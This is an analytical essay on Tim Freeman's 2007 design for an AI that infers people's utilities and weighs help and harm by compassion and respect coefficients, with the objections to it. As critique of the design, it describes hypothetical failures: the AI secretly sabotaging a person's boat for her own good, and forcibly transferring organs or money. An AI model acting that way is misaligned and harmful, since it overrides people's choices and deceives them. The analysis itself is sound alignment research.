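# Objections to Tim Freeman's proposal for an AI motivated by compassion and respect

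## What did Freeman propose, and who discussed it?

Tim Freeman published *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence*, a paper with accompanying code, on his website in 2007. It describes an AI that watches how people behave, infers what each of them wants, and chooses its actions by how much they would help or harm those people. For each person, the AI has a compassion coefficient, which is the weight it gives to making that person better off, and a respect coefficient, which is the weight it gives to not making that person worse off.

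Freeman was writing for the small audience of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and other very advanced technology that regularly discussed "Friendly AI". The term goes back to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. This near-book-length document came from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. On SL4, and later on the discussion site LessWrong, "Friendly AI" meant a very capable AI whose effect on people is good by design. This definition doesn't specify what counts as good, or for whom.

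SL4 subscribers had argued about where an AI's values should come from before Freeman made his proposal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, posted *SIAI critique*, an attack on the Singularity Institute's guidelines, to SL4 and a second list, and a lively discussion followed. When someone defended the guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. Freeman's design derives the AI's values by combining the observed wants of the people around it according to a fixed rule.

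### The exchanges

Freeman pointed SL4 to the paper on 21 November 2007, in a thread about building a Friendly AI out of an obedient one. He warned that the paper needed revision and "hasn't yet made sense to someone who I didn't explain it to ...". Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, read it and sent objections. Freeman (2007) answered that same evening in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, a message whose subject line abbreviates the paper's title. Dai had asked how the AI would interpret a spoken request to fetch an apple, and how it could add up different people's wants that have no common scale. Freeman thought the design could handle both, but he accepted that the paper should treat the apple case more explicitly and that he had not explained his handling of scale in the best place.

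Freeman's second reply, *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (2007), went to Joshua Fox on 9 December. Fox doubted that compassion and respect needed separate coefficients, and suggested that the AI might discount the future instead of cutting it off at a fixed date. Freeman answered those points but wrote near the top of the email that he was skipping "some good stuff" because he had no adequate response yet. The email does not include the material he skipped. Dai's and Fox's objections are known from the passages that Freeman quoted, so some of their context is missing, as is at least one part of Fox's case.

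Two days later, Peter McCluskey (2007) wrote a blog post, *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, to amplify some of the criticism from SL4. He first praised Freeman's paper for clarifying many of the issues and coming close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. His main complaint was that Freeman adjusted the design to reproduce present-day intuitions, for instance about whether the AI pays the grocer. McCluskey also found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer what people want, though he allowed that the source code, which he had not read, might supply one. This gives some support to Freeman's own warning, since a sympathetic reader had finished the paper without learning how its central mechanism works.

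The proposal drew a little discussion on LessWrong, which opened in 2009. In a discussion of learning goals from behaviour, one commenter linked to the paper, and the person who replied found the idea similar to his own but thought its notions of "human", "belief" and the like were ad hoc. An account named Tim_Freeman also left comments on the site. In one undated comment, the commenter disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, on two points relevant to the 2007 design, defending a limited time horizon (a future date after which the AI ignores consequences) and arguing against letting utilities grow without limit.

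### From behaviour to utilities

Freeman's two emails describe an AI that starts from observations of what people do and generates explanations of them. Freeman uses "explanation" to mean a candidate program that accounts for people's behaviour by their perceptions, beliefs and goals.

Suppose a woman opens a kitchen cupboard, looks inside, closes it, walks to a shop and buys coffee. One explanation is that she wanted to drink coffee and mistakenly believed there was some in the cupboard until she looked. Another is that she likes opening cupboards and, separately, likes buying coffee she will never drink. Both explanations fit what she did, but what the AI should do for her depends greatly on which is true.

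The paper showed the parts of an explanation as ovals in a diagram, with labels such as "Beliefs" and "Mind-Physics". The beliefs part takes an estimate of the person's state of mind as input. Its output includes what the person expects the AI to do, which is how the design accounts for people who act with the AI in mind.

Freeman told Dai that the AI explains all the humans at once, so its interpretation of one person depends partly on how the others have behaved. This seems to have an important consequence that the emails do not discuss. A program that describes the human mind once and reuses that description for each person will usually be shorter than one with a separate theory for every individual. If the AI favours short programs, it will therefore lean towards explanations in which people's minds work alike.

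It does favour them, by way of the speed prior. A prior is a set of starting probabilities, the ones a reasoner holds before looking at the evidence. The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives higher starting probabilities to short programs that run fast. In one simple version, a program that is L bits long and runs for t steps gets a weight proportional to

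2^(−L) / t

so that one extra bit halves the weight, and so does doubling the running time. An explanation three bits longer than its rival, and just as quick, starts with an eighth of the rival's weight. An explanation of the same length that takes eight times as long also starts with an eighth. Freeman's emails name the speed prior without saying which version he used. What he relied on was the general effect, that the simplest explanations tend to dominate. In the coffee example, the AI would settle on the first explanation if one goal and one mistaken belief take less code than two unrelated tastes.

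Each explanation yields a utility function for each person. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the person prefers. Freeman required this to be a whole number that fits in a set number of bits. With ten bits, the scale runs from 0 to 1023, the range he used as an example. Utility is therefore bounded, meaning that no outcome can be worth more to anyone than the top of the scale, or less than the bottom. In the code, a parameter called "utility_bits" set the size of the scale. If an explanation gave utilities outside the scale, the code treated it as broken and it contributed nothing to the result.

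The bound is partly a defence against very large promises. Without one, an outcome with a tiny probability can outweigh everything else if the stakes are big enough. This is the problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of Heaven should settle how a person lives. Freeman linked the bound to a passage on the wager in his paper. On a scale that stops at 1023, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best possible outcome is worth about a millionth of a point, so the AI can mostly ignore it. Tim_Freeman was still making this argument on LessWrong, using numbers so large that they need special notation.

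### From utilities to a plan

The AI now has an estimate of how good each outcome would be for each person, and it has to choose. To his November correspondent Freeman described the AI's own utility as a weighted average of everyone's utilities. The December email is more exact, and it brings in the two coefficients. When an action helps someone, the AI multiplies the gain by that person's compassion coefficient. When an action harms someone, it multiplies the loss, which is a negative number, by that person's respect coefficient. The AI's score for the action is the sum of these contributions:

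Score = Σᵢ [ cᵢ · max(0, uᵢ − bᵢ) + rᵢ · min(0, uᵢ − bᵢ) ]

Here uᵢ is the estimated utility of person i if the AI carries out the plan, cᵢ is that person's compassion coefficient, and rᵢ is their respect coefficient. Their baseline utility, bᵢ, is the utility they would have in the outcome used to judge whether the plan helps or harms them. Only one half of the bracket applies to each person, because nobody can be both above and below the baseline. The formula is reconstructed from Freeman's verbal description, which he prefaced with "roughly speaking", and it may differ from the paper's version.

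Suppose Ann and Bob are both at 500 on the scale, with compassion coefficients of 1 and respect coefficients of 10. Freeman guessed that ten to one was a suitable ratio. A plan that raises Ann to 560 and lowers Bob to 490 scores 60 for her gain and −100 for his loss, a total of −40. Leaving both where they are scores 0, so the AI rejects the plan, even though Ann would gain six times what Bob would lose. If all the coefficients were 1, the plan would score 50 and the AI would carry it out.

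In the last step, the AI searches for the plan with the best score, counting consequences up to its time horizon. Freeman told Fox that he needed the horizon because he did not know how to bound the search without one.

### What the emails leave open

The most serious gap is the baseline, which the scoring rule depends on but neither email defines. If compassion and respect had equal weight, this would hardly matter, because the baseline would subtract the same amount from every plan's score without changing their ranking. But when harm counts for more than help, the choice of baseline can reverse a decision.

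The AI's decision can depend on the baseline it uses to measure harm. Suppose Ann and Bob are both at 500 points and Bob is about to receive a windfall that will take him to 520. The AI could divert it to Ann, who needs it more and would rise to 560. If the baseline is how things stand today, diverting the windfall harms no one, because Bob stays at 500. The plan scores 60 for Ann's gain, against 20 for doing nothing, so the AI diverts the windfall. If the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing, Bob loses 20 points and the AI multiplies that loss by ten. The plan then scores −140, against 0 for doing nothing, so the AI lets Bob keep the windfall.

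A remark in Freeman's December email hints at the baseline he had in mind. He says that an AI with respect but no compassion would probably kill itself if it had a metabolism like his, to avoid using up oxygen that others could breathe. This makes little sense if the baseline is the AI sitting idle and breathing, because sitting idle would then harm nobody by definition, and an AI without compassion would see nothing to gain from leaving others more air. The remark fits better with a baseline in which the AI is absent, though it would also fit a comparison with the present state of the world. Freeman was making a different point at the time, so the remark is weak evidence.

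A smaller ambiguity is how the AI combines its explanations. Suppose two explanations carry equal weight, and a plan gains Bob 50 points according to one and loses him 50 according to the other. If the AI averages first, Bob's expected change is zero, so he contributes nothing to the score. If it scores each explanation separately and then averages, with the same coefficients as before, he contributes half of 50 plus half of −500, or −225. The second AI would be far more cautious whenever it was unsure what people wanted. Freeman refers to "the AI's estimate" of how much someone gained, which sounds like averaging first, but he may not have meant the phrase so precisely.

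Several other settings are missing from the emails and McCluskey's post, including the length of the horizon and a definition of who counts as a person. Freeman writes of "people" and "humans" throughout, which covers most cases but does not settle what the AI owes to infants, people not yet born, or animals. The paper and the code may well have specified all of this, but it is uncertain whether copies of either survive.

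The code existed, and Freeman had run it. He gave Dai the names of two of its files, one for inferring utilities and one for planning. He said he was glad he had tested the code thoroughly, but did not say what he had tested it on. At least one important setting was not yet based on data. Freeman told Fox that the ratio of ten was a guess, and that finding the right figure would require showing the AI videos of violent crime and comparing its estimates for the victims and the perpetrators.

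## Can an AI work out what people want from what they do?

Freeman's AI can help people only if it estimates their utilities correctly, and its only evidence is their behaviour. Wei Dai's first objection concerned a case where that behaviour is a spoken request.

### The apple request

Suppose someone says to the AI, "please get an apple for me." Dai pointed out that the request doesn't specify whether to buy the apple or pick it, or which shop to use. Freeman's design treats speech like any other behaviour, so the AI has to explain the request by what the speaker hoped to achieve by making it. Dai thought this was circular, because what the speaker hopes to achieve depends on what he expects the AI to do, and what the AI will do depends on what it believes he expects. The AI therefore seems to need to know how it will interpret the request before it can interpret it.

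Freeman answered that the circle "doesn't go around as much as you say". Each of the AI's candidate explanations includes a guess at the speaker's beliefs, among them his belief about what the AI will do. The AI estimates that belief the same way it estimates his others, such as what he thinks is in the cupboard, and the belief can be wrong. If the speaker also reasons about what the AI thinks he thinks, that reasoning is part of the explanation's model of his beliefs. Freeman argued that the preference for simple explanations keeps this reasoning from going on forever.

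Simplicity alone doesn't justify that last step. A program that repeats "he thinks that I think that he thinks" without end can be very short, because a loop takes only a line or two of code. The speed prior excludes such a program because this prior penalises running time as well as length. If every extra layer of reflection doubled the running time, an explanation with ten extra layers would start with about a thousandth of the weight, and one that never finished would have none. Freeman's conclusion therefore holds for the prior he chose. The AI will be slow to conclude that people are reasoning about it in elaborate ways, but it can still do so when no simpler explanation fits their behaviour.

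This shows that the design gives a definite answer, but not that the answer is what the speaker meant. Freeman made no prediction about the apple. He replied that the result would depend on the past behaviour of the speaker and everyone else, which Dai had not specified, and that he lacked the brainpower to run the algorithm himself. That is a fair response to a hypothetical question, but it leaves the exchange with no example of the design interpreting a request correctly.

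The reply also leaves part of Dai's circularity objection unanswered, because people adapt to the machines they use. Suppose the AI always buys apples from the nearest shop and charges Ann for them. Once she has learned this, she asks only when she is willing to pay, and the AI can correctly infer that she is. If the AI had started by picking apples in her garden, she would ask whenever she wanted a free one, and the AI could correctly infer that too. In either case, her requests would fit the AI's habit without showing which habit she would have preferred. Much could depend on the AI's earliest guesses, which it makes when it has the least evidence.

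### Mistakes that do not come from false beliefs

Freeman's design can attribute some apparently irrational behaviour to false beliefs. For example, the woman who looks for coffee in an empty cupboard is making a sensible attempt to get something she wants if she believes the coffee is there.

Many mistakes are harder to explain this way. Consider a man who buys cigarettes every morning, tells his friends that he wants to quit, and throws the rest of the packet away every night. He knows what smoking does to him. The AI could suppose that he wants to smoke and says otherwise to please his friends, that he forgets the dangers overnight, or that he wants to quit but gives in to cravings. It should bring him cigarettes if it thinks he wants to smoke, but help him avoid them if it thinks he wants to quit.

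To attribute the smoking to cravings, the AI needs a model of how people fail to act on their own goals, which Freeman's emails do not describe. The part of his diagram labelled "Mind-Physics" may have modelled how a person's state of mind changes, in which case it could include cravings. In December Freeman suggested that the AI might guess how to discount the future while guessing people's utilities. If this meant learning how impatient people are, it would help with some cases like the smoker's. But Freeman offered the idea as a possible solution to the time horizon problem and did not say how it would work.

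Machine learning researchers had been publishing on the same problem since 2000, calling it inverse reinforcement learning: inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a common assumption in this field, that people usually choose what is better for them and depart from it at random. This works for occasional slips, which tend to cancel out, but fails when people repeat the same mistake, because each repetition looks like further evidence of a preference. Every packet the smoker buys, for example, makes it seem more likely that he wants to smoke.

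Researchers have had some success inferring what people want when they make particular kinds of mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific flaws in their planning, such as shortsightedness. A general method would have to cover much stranger errors. In one experiment Mindermann and Armstrong discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would be hard to describe this as a false belief about chocolate. To correct for the bias, an AI would need to know its size for each kind of goods and perhaps for each person.

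Peter McCluskey complained that the paper left the inference of utilities unclear, and in cases like these the result depends on those details. He was sympathetic to the general approach, which he thought was roughly how humans at their best make the same judgments. He wanted Freeman to rely on it more, arguing that if property rights are good for people, an AI that had inferred their utilities should discover this without special instructions. His argument depended on people having other ways to verify that the AI was serving them. Without them, people could not easily tell whether a surprising decision came from a better understanding of their wants or from a mistake about them.

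### Why simplicity is not enough

Freeman relied on simplicity to select among explanations that fit the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong proved a result that counts heavily against this. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, and does much the same job as a utility function. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Together they produce the person's policy, π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

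p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong give the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows π perfectly. More observation can't help it, because it can already predict everything the person will do. It has to infer p and R from π.

If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the behaviour π anyway. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever the AI does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The AI can't use the person's behaviour to rule that function out, so it may do very badly by what the person wants.

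The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. To see why it fails, suppose that a man can choose between an apple, a pear and nothing, and that he always chooses the apple. Here are two explanations of him on Freeman's scale from 0 to 1023:

| Outcome | Utility if he always picks what is best for him | Utility if he always picks what is worst for him |
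|---|---|---|
| Apple | 900 | 123 |
| Pear | 500 | 523 |
| Nothing | 100 | 923 |

A perfect planner with the utilities in the middle column takes the apple because its utility, 900, is the highest. A perfectly bad planner with the utilities in the right-hand column also takes the apple, because its utility, 123, is the lowest. The two planners would behave identically in every situation, but an AI designed to help them should give the first an apple and the second nothing.

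Neither explanation is much simpler. To get from one to the other, a programmer only has to subtract each utility from 1023 and replace "pick the highest" with "pick the lowest". In Mindermann and Armstrong's notation, −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The same change can be made to a realistic planner with all the usual human biases, and it adds about as little code. So however complicated the correct explanation is, there is always an explanation of similar length in which the person wants the opposite.

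Other bad explanations may be simpler than the correct one. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as he does anyway. Another is that he wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he is doing, so he never makes mistakes. A few lines of code can turn the correct explanation into either of these, by using it to predict the person's behaviour and then discarding its account of what he wants. So these explanations can never be much longer than the correct one, and they will be shorter if there is any more concise way to describe the behaviour.

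Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a correct account of someone's wants and biases probably has to contain a great deal of information about which of his actions are mistakes, and they think much of this information cannot be inferred from his behaviour. They note that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person. This part of their case is a conjecture supported by evidence from psychology, and the result about opposite wants does not depend on it.

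The theorem applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. This restriction is needed because the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was very short. But to do that, the programmer would already have to know a lot about what people want.

### Does the theorem apply to Freeman's design?

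Freeman's AI also treats behaviour as the evidence and uses simplicity to decide between explanations that fit it. It measures simplicity with the speed prior, which counts running time as well as program length. Mindermann and Armstrong's main argument counts only program length, though they discuss measures that include running time in an appendix. The difference seems unimportant in the case of opposite wants, because reversing a few signs adds hardly any running time. The speed prior might even favour some of the other bad explanations, because a program that predicts a man's habits directly could run faster than one that works out his goals and then searches for ways to achieve them.

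Explaining everyone at once doesn't help Freeman's AI either. A shared description of the human mind makes the correct explanation shorter per person, but a programmer can just as easily reverse that description so that it describes everyone as wanting the opposite of what they seem to want. Bounded utility doesn't exclude this, because if a person's utilities lie between 0 and 1023, the reversed ones do too.

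It is less clear whether Freeman's design shares the theorem's remaining assumption, that any planner can be chosen, including a perfectly bad one. His diagram divided the mind into labelled parts, and his code may have required every explanation to use a planner that tries to get what the person wants. If so, the AI would never consider a perfectly bad planner, but it would have to explain every mistake by strange beliefs or strange wants, which is the difficulty with the smoker. If the code allowed other planners, it could describe the smoker's cravings, but it would also allow explanations in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want.

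A fixed planner might not be enough. Suppose the man hates apples and is excellent at pursuing his goals, but believes that asking for an apple is the best way to avoid getting one. This explanation also predicts that he asks for apples. After he has received a hundred of them, the belief becomes absurd, but the AI will notice this only if its explanations must assume that people learn from what they see. Freeman's design modelled perception, so it may have included this requirement, but his emails do not mention it.

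Mindermann and Armstrong call requirements of this kind "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody can derive from observation alone. They argue that humans must share some, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. This partly answers McCluskey. Humans may well infer wants from behaviour roughly as he had in mind, but they start with more than a preference for simple explanations.

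Armstrong then looked for assumptions an AI could use. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a response on LessWrong, describes his plan, which starts from simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI would sort these comparisons by level, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down into a utility function. The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes would then count for more than his wish for a cigarette. The designers would be choosing this ranking, and many people would agree with it, but the smoker's purchases could never show that it was correct.

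### The exchange under "Siren worlds"

Four years before the theorem, readers of Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) discussed a related problem on LessWrong. One commenter said that an AI trained on examples labelled good or bad might learn to value whatever physically accompanies the label, such as someone pressing a reward button, and miss the intention behind it. The commenter asked whether an AI could treat the examples as signs that someone was pursuing a goal, and learn that goal. A second commenter replied with a link to Freeman's paper.

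The commenter who asked the question agreed that the idea was very similar, but objected to Freeman's "ad-hoc notions" of human, behaviour, perception and belief, and preferred a more mathematical treatment. "Ad-hoc" is a fair description of a diagram with hand-drawn parts, but the later theorem makes some structure of this kind look necessary, because a general preference for simplicity can't supply it. The notion of a human is also useful. Another reply in the thread warned that an AI looking for goals in general might find the goals of something acting on people instead of the people's own. An advertising campaign could be an example. Freeman's AI at least starts by looking for what particular humans want, though it could still mistake an employer's goals for those of an obedient employee.

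Asking for an exact definition may be unrealistic. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, another LessWrong post, doubted that human motivation has an unambiguous mathematical definition. The commenter suggested that a learner could pick up the concept from about ten central examples, such as a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X". These examples would give the AI a normative assumption and allow for unclear cases. But they wouldn't settle what the AI should do in those cases, which may include the smoker.

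The commenter who found Freeman's notions ad hoc also wanted the AI to have "uncertain/probabilistic beliefs about the learned utility function". The design Freeman described in his emails already had such beliefs. He told Dai in 2007 that the AI considers many explanations and gives each a probability, so it never has to settle on a single utility function.

How much this uncertainty helps depends on how the AI combines its explanations, which the emails leave unclear. Suppose only two explanations of Bob remain, the correct one and its opposite, and a plan would gain him 50 points by the correct one. If the AI averages them with equal weight, every outcome scores 511.5 and the AI learns nothing about what Bob wants. If the correct explanation has even slightly more weight, the plan's average gain is positive, though smaller than it should be. But if the AI scores each explanation separately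 and multiplies harm by ten, it will reject the plan unless the opposite explanation has less than one eleventh of the weight. Under the speed prior, the opposite explanation would have to be at least four bits longer for that to happen, assuming both run equally fast. Observing Bob for longer would not change the ratio of their weights, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

The same commenter would prefer to model individual minds directly, as in Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity", a proposal to define an AI's goals by what a modelled human would conclude after extensive reflection. This avoids Freeman's problem of separating a person's wants from their mistakes, since the AI can take the model's conclusions as they stand. But it assumes instead that people's conclusions under those conditions are a good guide to what they want.

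Armstrong's post was partly a criticism of Christiano's proposal, but its main argument also applies to Freeman's. Armstrong imagined people searching through all possible future worlds for the one that best passed their inspection. Their criteria would only roughly match what they valued, so the search would tend to find worlds that passed inspection very well but might be terrible in other ways. Freeman's AI, as he described it in the emails, searches for the plan with the highest estimated utility. If its estimates are slightly wrong, the search will favour plans whose benefits it has overestimated, and a more thorough search will find more of these plans. To reduce the problem, Armstrong suggested accepting any world that was good enough, or searching fewer worlds.

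## How should help and harm to different people be weighed?

Even an AI that knew exactly what Ann and Bob each wanted would sometimes have to choose between them. Wei Dai's second objection was that their behaviour gives the AI no scale for comparing one person's wants with the other's.

### Dai's objection about scale

Suppose Ann would be equally happy with a pear or with a coin toss between an apple and nothing. An AI can describe her with the numbers 0 for nothing, 50 for a pear and 100 for an apple. The numbers 0, 500 and 1000 describe her just as well, and so do 20, 70 and 120. In general, if a utility function u predicts someone's choices, then so does

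u′ = a·u + b

for any number b and any positive a. Whichever option was best on average under u is still best under u′. The coin toss shows that a pear lies halfway between the other two outcomes for Ann, but it doesn't show how far apart they are.

This causes no problem until the AI adds Ann's numbers to someone else's. Suppose there is one apple left, and Bob's utility is 0 with nothing and 500 with an apple. The AI should give the apple to Bob if it is worth 100 to Ann, but to Ann if it is worth 1000 to her. Her actions so far are consistent with both values. Dai called this the well-known problem of interpersonal comparison of utility, which means judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

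Freeman replied that his bounded scale dealt with the problem. Many of the constants Dai had in mind would push an explanation outside the range. If Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 1023, the AI can average them.

The bound excludes many constants, but far too few. The values 0 and 100 fit between 0 and 1023, and so do 0 and 1000. For Ann's three outcomes, 261,632 sets of evenly spaced whole numbers fit in the range, and all of them predict the same choices. Depending on the set, an apple is worth from 2 to 1022 points more to her than nothing.

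The speed prior would still favour some of these sets over others, which gives Freeman's design a better defence than the one he gave. The AI explains everyone's behaviour at once, so the shortest program probably computes all the utilities with one shared routine. Giving Ann a private multiplier would lengthen the program without improving its predictions. The AI would therefore tend to put people on a common scale by default.

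But there can be more than one common scale. Suppose Ann will walk up to five minutes for a coffee and Bob up to twenty. One routine subtracts 1 point for every minute anyone walks, so a coffee is worth 5 points to Ann and 20 to Bob. Another makes a coffee worth 20 points to everybody, so Ann loses 4 points for each minute she walks and Bob loses 1. The routines are about equally simple and predict the same walks. An AI with one free coffee to give away would choose Bob if it used the first routine, but would have no preference if it used the second. If it could instead save one of them a ten-minute walk, it would favour Ann only if it used the second.

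### Stretching everyone to the same length

Freeman could remove this freedom by requiring every person's scale to use the whole range, with 0 for the worst outcome and 1023 for the best. He may have meant this when he wrote that each person's utility "runs from (say) 0 to 1023", but the check he described in the code only rejects values outside the range.

Philosophers and economists call this the zero-one rule. Daniel Hausman gave it a qualified defense in a 1995 article, arguing that it is the only correct way to compare how far two people's preferences are satisfied, provided that their utilities are bounded. He reasons that a person at the bottom of her scale has none of her preferences satisfied, so nobody else at the bottom can have fewer satisfied. The same reasoning applies at the top. Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, posted a machine-written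 summary of the article, and Hausman called the summary accurate.

Hausman thought the rule's results were so far from people's moral judgments that well-being could not be the satisfaction of preferences. He did not conclude that anyone should use the rule to share things out. For example, under the rule, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their actual lives lie further below the best they can conceive. The economist Peter Hammond had objected that the rule rewards the greedy, since bringing a greedy person nine tenths of the way up his scale takes much more than doing the same for someone with modest wants. Hausman agreed that this was unfair, and blamed the preference view.

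In Freeman's design, the rule would also penalise people who care about one thing above all. For a pilgrim, reaching a certain shrine might account for 900 of the 1023 points. If the shrine is destroyed, everything else he values, including staying alive, can be worth only 123 points in total. The AI would then count his death as a much smaller loss than the death of a neighbour with more ordinary tastes.

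Other philosophers dispute that the rule is the only option. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) remarks that there are at least as many views on how to compare people's welfare as there are authors on the subject.

### Does it help that people make these comparisons?

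Freeman also argued more generally that there must be an algorithm for comparing different people's desires, since humans can make such comparisons. For example, he wanted to stay alive the next day and Dai probably wanted to eat dinner, and he expected everyone to agree that his own desire was greater. He based his argument on the Church–Turing thesis, which he took to imply that a computer can in principle carry out any reasoning that a person can.

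This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the comparison is impossible, but it doesn't show what algorithm people use. The design would need to reproduce that algorithm or improve on it, and Freeman's argument gives no reason to think that averaging bounded whole numbers does either. There may not even be a single human algorithm, because people who agree that a death matters more than a dinner disagree about harder cases, such as whether a musician's loss of hearing is worse than a runner's loss of a leg.

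The example is also easier than it looks, because nearly everyone would skip dinner to stay alive. Freeman and Dai only have to assume they are roughly alike, and the AI's shared routine would probably get this case right for the same reason. It is less clear what the AI should do when people's choices differ, as with the walks for coffee.

Hausman accepted that people compare each other's welfare all the time, but saw little reason to think they are comparing how well their preferences are satisfied. They may be judging health, suffering or prospects, or imagining themselves in the other person's place. If so, their comparisons use information that a utility function inferred from choices leaves out.

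Freeman asked for better ideas and pointed out that a Friendly AI will routinely have to choose between helping one person and helping another. He was right that it can't avoid the problem, since an AI that refuses to compare Ann with Bob still has to do something with the apple. His design lets a programmer set the exchange rate between people by hand, because multiplying both of Ann's coefficients by ten has the same effect as stretching her scale tenfold. The emails don't explain how to choose the coefficients.

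### Why separate respect from compassion?

Joshua Fox accepted that the AI could give different people different weights, but asked why it needed two weights for each person. He understood compassion and respect to both mean that the AI's utility function should match another agent's, with compassion covering the positive part and respect the negative part.

One weight per person can't replace separate weights for gains and losses, because the same person may gain from one plan and lose from another. Suppose the AI gives Bob a weight of 10, to protect him, and Ann a weight of 1. It will be reluctant to take anything from Bob, but it will take 9 points from Ann to give Bob 1. To make it reluctant to take from either of them, the programmer has to weight losses more heavily than gains.

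Freeman answered Fox by going through the possible settings. He ruled out negative coefficients as not Friendly, since the AI would then try to hurt people or avoid helping them. He thought that setting respect positive but lower than compassion would be useless and have consequences that are hard to understand. An example supports him. If respect is half of compassion, a plan in which Bob loses 100 points and Ann gains 51 scores 51 − 50 = 1, so the AI carries it out even though Bob loses almost twice what Ann gains.

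Fox's alternative is equal coefficients. Freeman predicted that these would lead to "Robin Hood" behaviour, in which the AI takes from one person whenever someone else needs the thing slightly more. He said the AI could forcibly transfer money and even internal organs. People who had higher status than their neighbours, and enjoyed it, would want to get rid of the AI. To avoid that conflict, Freeman looked for a ratio at which the vast majority of people would be no worse off if someone built the AI and it worked as designed.

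At the other extreme, an AI with far more respect than compassion tends to do nothing, because almost any action harms someone a little. Suppose that sending an ambulance gains a patient 500 points and delays twenty drivers, who lose 1 point each. The AI sends the ambulance if its ratio of respect to compassion is 10, but not if the ratio is above 25. Whole-number utilities might soften this effect, since a small harm may not lower anyone's utility by a full point. But then the AI could take a tiny amount from each of a million people and count no harm.

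Freeman chose to set the ratio as high as possible while still motivating the AI to prevent most violent crime. Two invented cases illustrate this, with compassion set at 1 and points measured against what would happen if the AI did not intervene. In the first, a forced transfer takes 3 points from one person and gives another 5. In the second, the AI stops an attack, so the attacker loses 40 points and the victim is spared a loss of 600.

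| Case | Score at ratio 1 | Score at ratio 10 | Ratio above which the AI stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced transfer | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 30 = −25 | 5/3, or about 1.7 |
| Stopping the attack | 600 − 40 = 560 | 600 − 400 = 200 | 600/40 = 15 |

The AI intervenes only if the total gain divided by the total loss is greater than the ratio. At a ratio of 1, it intervenes in both cases. At 10, it leaves the property alone and stops the attack, as Freeman intended. Above 15, it lets the attack happen.

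Freeman's answer to Fox succeeds in one respect, because separate coefficients produce a combination of decisions that most people would want and that equal coefficients cannot produce. But the rule responds only to the sizes of the gain and the loss, so it protects an attacker more the more he enjoys the crime. If he wanted his victim's money badly enough to lose 100 points when stopped, the gain would be only six times the loss, and at a ratio of 10 the AI would let him go ahead.

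The AI could also still force organ transfers. Suppose a healthy man would lose 50 points if his kidney were taken, and a dying patient would gain 700 by receiving it. At a ratio of 10, the transfer scores 700 − 500 = 200, exactly as much as stopping the attack. A ratio above 14 would protect the man's kidney, but the AI would then stop only attacks in which the victim's loss was more than 14 times the attacker's gain. No single ratio can both protect the kidney and stop the attacker who stands to lose 100. Most people would say that the man has a right to his kidney and the attacker has no right to the money, but neither coefficient represents that difference. A programmer could lower the respect coefficients of violent people, but the AI would then care less about harming them in everything it did, and someone would have to decide who counted as violent.

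Freeman's proposal to measure the right ratio using videos of violent crime would also raise Dai's objection again, because the AI would have to compare victims' and perpetrators' gains and losses on a common scale. If it underestimated a victim's losses by a factor of ten, stopping the attack in the table would appear to spare him only 60 points, and the AI would let the attack happen at any ratio above 1.5.

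### What counts as harm, and is avoiding it respect?

The table assumes a baseline in which the AI does nothing and the attack happens, so stopping the attack counts as harming the attacker. If the baseline is the situation just before the attack, stopping it harms nobody and scores 0. Letting it happen gives the attacker 40 points and takes 600 from the victim. At a ratio of 10, that scores 40 − 6000 = −5960. With this baseline, raising the ratio makes the AI favor preventing crime more strongly.

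Freeman's concern that too high a ratio would stop the AI from preventing crime makes sense only with the first kind of baseline. His remark about saving oxygen left two likely baselines, a world without the AI and the present state of the world. The concern about crime counts against the present state, so he was probably measuring harm against a world without the AI. His aim that most people should be no worse off if someone built the AI also supports this reading.

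With any of these baselines, Freeman's "respect" is narrower than the ordinary word, which usually includes letting someone make her own decisions, even bad ones. Suppose Ann plans to leave a secure job to sail round the world, and the AI expects her to regret it. If it secretly sabotages her boat and she ends up 100 points better off, the sabotage counts as pure help. Her respect coefficient never enters the calculation, so raising it would not protect her. The AI would hold back only if it estimated that Ann's dislike of being manipulated outweighed what she gained from the sabotage. It would treat her independence as one preference to trade against her others.

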